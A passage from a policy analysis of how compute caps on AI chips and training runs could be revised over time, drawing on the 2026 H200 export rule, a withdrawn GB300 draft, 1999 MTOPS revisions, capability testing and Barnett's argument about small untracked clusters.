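The simplest method is to publish the future values along with the first one, as BIS did with its quarterly ceilings for approved companies. Buyers can plan ahead, and no one has to argue for each change. But errors in the forecast compound. If a regulator schedules growth of 2.5 times a year and the largest sites grow 3.3 times a year, the holder has 43 per cent of the intended share after three years. If a schedule lowers the cap on the assumption that efficiency triples each year, but it improves tenfold, the cap is 11 times too high after two years and may allow a model it was meant to prevent.

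A schedule also needs a rule for what happens after its last entry, and BIS's schedule had none. A regulator could write that the last growth rate continues until someone changes it.

Alternatively, a formula can tie the cap to something the regulator measures:

cap now = original cap × index now ÷ index at the start

A regulator concerned with the gap would most naturally index the cap to the size of the largest cluster. A cap set at half of the largest site in Epoch AI's records would have stood at 50,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025, 100,000 a month later, 185,000 that October and 550,000 in July 2026. It would then barely move for a year or more before jumping to about 1.75 million if the Cedar Rapids site opens as projected. The timing of everyone else's chip orders would therefore depend on one builder's construction schedule. Averaging over the ten largest sites would make the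 cap change more smoothly but respond more slowly. Because these sizes are mostly estimates, the regulator would also need a policy for chips bought under a cap based on an estimate that later turned out to be too high.

A formula for blocking a capability would divide the cap by the gain in training efficiency. Published estimates of that gain range from about 3 to 60 times a year, so after one year the formula could reduce a cap of 50,000 chips to 16,700 or to 830. A legislature seems unlikely to accept a formula with that much room for dispute.

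### A share of domestic sales

The H200 rule of January 2026 contains a relative cap, which moves with another quantity and so needs no forecast. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must show BIS that the aggregate TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of the aggregate TPP of that model shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count of US shipments runs from the model's first commercial delivery to the date of the licence application.

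Suppose Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to US customers, so up to 500,000 may go to China. If Nvidia then sells another 200,000 at home, it can cite 1.2 million in its next application, and the limit for China rises to 600,000 without any official revising it. Chips that American companies buy for data centres abroad don't count towards the US total. The limit never falls, because it is based on total past sales.

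BIS wrote that the rule's conditions are meant to keep the destination's advanced computing from exceeding the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States. That concern is about the gap between the two countries, so a relative cap fits it fairly well. But a relative cap does not stop China from reaching a fixed level of capability, because the limit on China rises automatically when American purchases rise.

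The 50 per cent cap doesn't give China half of American computing power, because it applies to each chip model separately and US buyers have largely moved on to newer chips that China can't have. Once US customers no longer buy H200s, the base stops growing and the relative cap becomes a fixed one, with all the problems of a fixed cap. New models don't add to the base, because BIS restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the US when it published the rule.

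The seller supplies the sales figures and benefits if they are high. Every two H200s sold in the United States allow one more sale to China, so a company with unsold stock might gain by discounting its chips for American buyers. BIS says it will routinely check what applicants certify. It also requires them to show that the exports won't delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from American users, and either condition could stop exports well before they reach 50 per cent of US sales.

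A think tank brief, IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, estimates the limit at about 890,000 chips. It assumes that US customers bought a little under two million H200s and MI325Xs in 2025. The rule counts sales from each model's launch, so any sales before 2025 would raise the estimate. The total combines separate allowances for Nvidia and AMD, and neither company can use the other's unused share. If all 890,000 were H200s, they would equal nearly 18 country quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule.

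IAPS calculates that this would increase China's total processing power to over 250 per cent above its projected 2026 baseline, which implies a baseline of less than half a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output alone at 880,000, so the percentage increase would probably be much smaller than IAPS expected, though still very large.

### Approvals without deliveries

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China, according to records released by a US House committee on 19 November and described in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). BIS approved 879,868, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). That total is within about 1 per cent of IAPS's estimate of the limit. BIS may have approved as much as its formula allowed, but the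 match could easily be a coincidence, since the total combines Nvidia's chips with AMD's.

A cap that adjusts automatically can still leave officials with a lot of discretion over who benefits. The formula left BIS to decide how to divide the chips. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received everything they asked for, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted.

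Few of the approved chips seem to have reached mainland China. By May, about ten companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but they held back after guidance from the Chinese government (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few" (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). China then let the first deliveries in under its own import licences, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

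That requirement is hard to reconcile with the US rule, which keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China and Macau. Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, is one of the few places that could satisfy both governments. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that, by November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

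Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending in late October. At the 2025 H100 price of $31,000, that is about 77,000 chips, while 600,000 would have cost $18.6 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales or the reported number is too high. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping these products to China and gave no reason.

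Chinese import policy, and later Nvidia's own decision, appear to have limited deliveries more than the 50 per cent cap did, so the episode is a poor test of whether a relative cap can hold back a determined buyer. It also gives regulators a good reason to base revisions on deliveries rather than approvals, since a regulator who counted 880,000 approvals as working chips would badly misjudge the gap.

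### A new reference chip

A government can also revise a limit by restating it in terms of newer chips. A draft US rule in March 2026 used Nvidia's GB300 as its reference chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s would have received expedited approval. Larger projects would have needed authorisation before applying for a licence, and their operators would have had to disclose their business activities and possibly accept inspections. At 200,000 GB300s for one operator in one country, the buyer would also have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have had to give security assurances.

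The draft's steps triggered conditions, so the draft was not itself a cumulative cap. Comparing its chip counts with those in the AI Diffusion Rule leads to the wrong conclusion.

| Limit | Chips | Million TPP | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, AI Diffusion Rule | 1,700 H100s | 26.9 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| First step, 2026 draft | 1,000 GB300s | 60 | 3,800 | 2,500 |
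| Approved company's 2027 ceiling, AI Diffusion Rule | 320,000 H100s | 5,064 | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| Upper step, 2026 draft | 200,000 GB300s | 12,000 | 758,000 | 505,000 |

Both of the draft's numbers allow more than twice as much TPP as the earlier ones, though they look lower. Even at 16 bits, the increase is about half. The draft would still have been stricter in other ways, such as applying its authorisation requirement even to the 18 allies that the AI Diffusion Rule had largely exempted.

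If a law set the cap at "1,000 of the leading chip" and officials updated the chip every generation, the number would stay at 1,000 while the computing power allowed multiplied. The public might not notice that the limit had changed. Officials can avoid this by publishing the old and new limits in the same unit of computing power.

The Commerce Department denied that it was returning to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Later in March, the government withdrew the draft from interagency review, and an official described the discussions as preliminary, according to Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*. November's Remote Access Rule went back to using TPP, with a threshold for restricted companies equal to only 200 GB300s.

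### Review by officials and experts

The US has revised computing limits by administrative decision before. In the 1990s, it controlled computer exports by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and sorted countries into tiers. Tier 1 contained the most trusted countries, and Tier 3 included China and Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the limits below which companies could export a computer without an individual licence.

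| Destination | Old limit (MTOPS) | New limit (MTOPS) | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 3 August 1999 |
| Tier 3, civilian users | 7,000 | 12,300 | 3 August 1999 |
| Tier 3, military users | 2,000 | 6,500 | About 180 days after a report to Congress |

The revision also moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland from Tier 2 to Tier 1, which shows that an authority can revise a system by regrouping the holders as well as by changing a number. (Poland was back in the middle group in 2025.)

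The delay for military users arose because their limit was tied to the threshold above which exporters had to notify the government in advance. Changing that threshold required a report to Congress, which the president sent on 26 July 1999, and then a wait of about six months. A similar wait would matter more today. In 180 days, clusters that grow 2.5-fold a year become 57 per cent larger. If training efficiency triples each year, a fixed stock of chips can do 1.7 times as much by the end of the wait. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, it can do three times as much.

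The analogy with a cumulative cap is limited. The old rules restricted the speed of each computer, so a buyer could have many machines below the limit, and no one needed to count them. Officials were also raising the limits, so any delay kept the controls stricter than intended, and computer sellers had a strong incentive to press them to act. When a regulator is late to lower a cap, it stays looser than intended, and both chipmakers and holders benefit from the delay. The 1999 revision is therefore encouraging for a regulator who wants to preserve a share, but it provides very little evidence on whether a government could repeatedly lower a limit.

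Al Ramiah and colleagues propose convening an expert panel regularly and giving regulators the power to act quickly on its advice. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's compute threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, without full approval by Parliament.

Even a cap that can be revised quickly needs a margin. Suppose a panel meets once a year and its decisions take six months to come into force. If efficiency triples each year, a cap based on the evidence at one meeting will be 5.2 times too high just before the next revision takes effect. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the cap will be 32 times too high. A regulator who wants the cap to work throughout the period has to set it lower by that factor at the start, or have the panel meet more often.

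The cap also needs a default for when the panel can't agree. If the aim is to block a capability, the safer default is for the cap to fall by a set percentage each year unless the panel votes to stop the reduction. Holders would then have to present evidence for keeping their allowance, instead of keeping it whenever the panel deadlocks. This works only if the authority can enforce the cut.

### Recalibration by testing

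A panel still needs a way to choose the new threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests. The regulator would record how much training compute the best models needed to reach a certain score, and lower the threshold when a new model reached that score with less compute. In the simplest version, a tenfold reduction in compute would cut the threshold to a tenth.

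A broad set of tests only has to show that developers can now get the same general performance with less compute. This is easier than testing for dangerous capabilities, which was rejected as a trigger. But it still assumes that danger rises with general performance, and a specialised model might become dangerous in one field without performing well overall.

The results could also vary widely depending on which models were compared. Alibaba's tenfold saving between two Qwen models would cut a cap of 50,000 chips to 5,000. DeepSeek's match with Grok 4, applied mechanically, would cut the same cap to about 380 in under three months. Neither number would be sensible on its own. A regulator would do better to compare many models and act only when several independent developers had achieved similar savings.

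A regulator could check a cap more directly by testing models trained just below it. If the cap on training runs is 10^26 FLOP, for example, then every six months the regulator could test the best models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for the capability it fears. If the models are getting close to that capability, the regulator would lower the cap. If they remain far from it, the regulator would have some evidence that it could leave the cap alone or even raise it. Testers need enough time and computing power from the regulator to get the best out of each model, because a weak test would make a dangerous cap look safe.

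A developer that wanted a high cap would have reason to hide its most efficient methods, submit a mediocre model or overstate the compute it had used. The regulator could penalise false reports, but it would still miss efficient methods that developers kept secret.

Testing also comes after training, so if the first model to fail the test is already dangerous, lowering the limit can only prevent later ones. Barnett stresses in *The Closing Window* that no one can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, because ordinary training produces many copies on different chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want a substantial safety margin until the science of testing improves, but they do not specify which tests to use or how large the margin should be.

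### How far a cap can fall

A regulator who keeps cutting a cap eventually reaches hardware that ordinary organisations own. The table assumes that the regulator cuts the cap in line with the annual gain in training efficiency. It shows how long the cap would take to fall to 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored, and then to a single H100. The cap starts at 1,600 chips, the figure obtained by applying MIRI's safety margin to a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

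| Starting cap (H100s) | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the cap is 16 H100s | Years until it is one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 1,600 | 3 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 1,600 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

A large initial safety margin shortens the cap's useful life. It gives better protection in the first years, but the regulator has to start looking for small clusters sooner.

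The search gets much harder as the cap falls. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. An inspectorate could plausibly visit every holder if they were divided into about 300 stocks of 50,000, but dividing them into clusters of 16 would make over 900,000 sites. Real hardware is far more concentrated than that, and Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But he adds that the absolute amount outside them is what matters. A small untracked share can be enough for a forbidden training run.

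A cap below about the same size also prevents a holder from running the best openly published models on its own machines at reasonable speed. The regulator could let holders rent computing power from a monitored data centre, which Barnett would encourage, but it would then be relying on more than the cap.

*The Closing Window* argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Barnett identifies two effects of better training methods. Authorities have to lower the permitted size of a training run in monitored data centres, and small clusters outside those centres become able to train a dangerous model unnoticed. Distributed training, in which developers link chips at different sites, makes the second effect worse because several permitted clusters can work on one model.

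Barnett considers several countermeasures. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce their permitted size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic or use intelligence agencies to find the sites. All of these take more effort or intrude more on ordinary users than watching a few large data centres, and a competent adversary might disguise the traffic. He rates the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method.

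He concludes that governments should act early, because they may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. He recommends tracking chips and fitting new ones with location checks that users can't turn off. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead, so that the hardware stays in large facilities. He presents these as relatively low-cost preparations that would make a later halt possible without imposing one now.

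There are good reasons to doubt how soon the window will close. If future methods help large training runs much more than small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, the cap can fall more slowly. But small models have also improved quickly in recent years, so this would probably delay reaching the lower limit without removing it. Restricting research, as Barnett proposes, could also delay it. With a starting cap of 50,000 chips, slowing the yearly gain from tenfold to threefold would double the time before the cap reached 16 chips.

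Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that the leading developers can use a delay to build defences. A cap therefore doesn't have to last forever where defences can catch up, as they may with software flaws.

The argument from uncertainty also has a weakness. If no one can see the point of no return, a government could be told to act early at any date, and no evidence would show that it was too soon. Barnett's best answer is that acting too early is easier to undo than acting too late, because a government can repeal a chip registry but can't recover millions of untracked chips. That is persuasive for a registry and for location checks, which leave buyers free to use their hardware. It is less persuasive for limits on sales to small buyers, which would hurt universities and small countries and strengthen the large cloud companies. Barnett lists the growing political influence of AI companies among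 the things that could make restraint impossible, and some of those companies are also large cloud providers.
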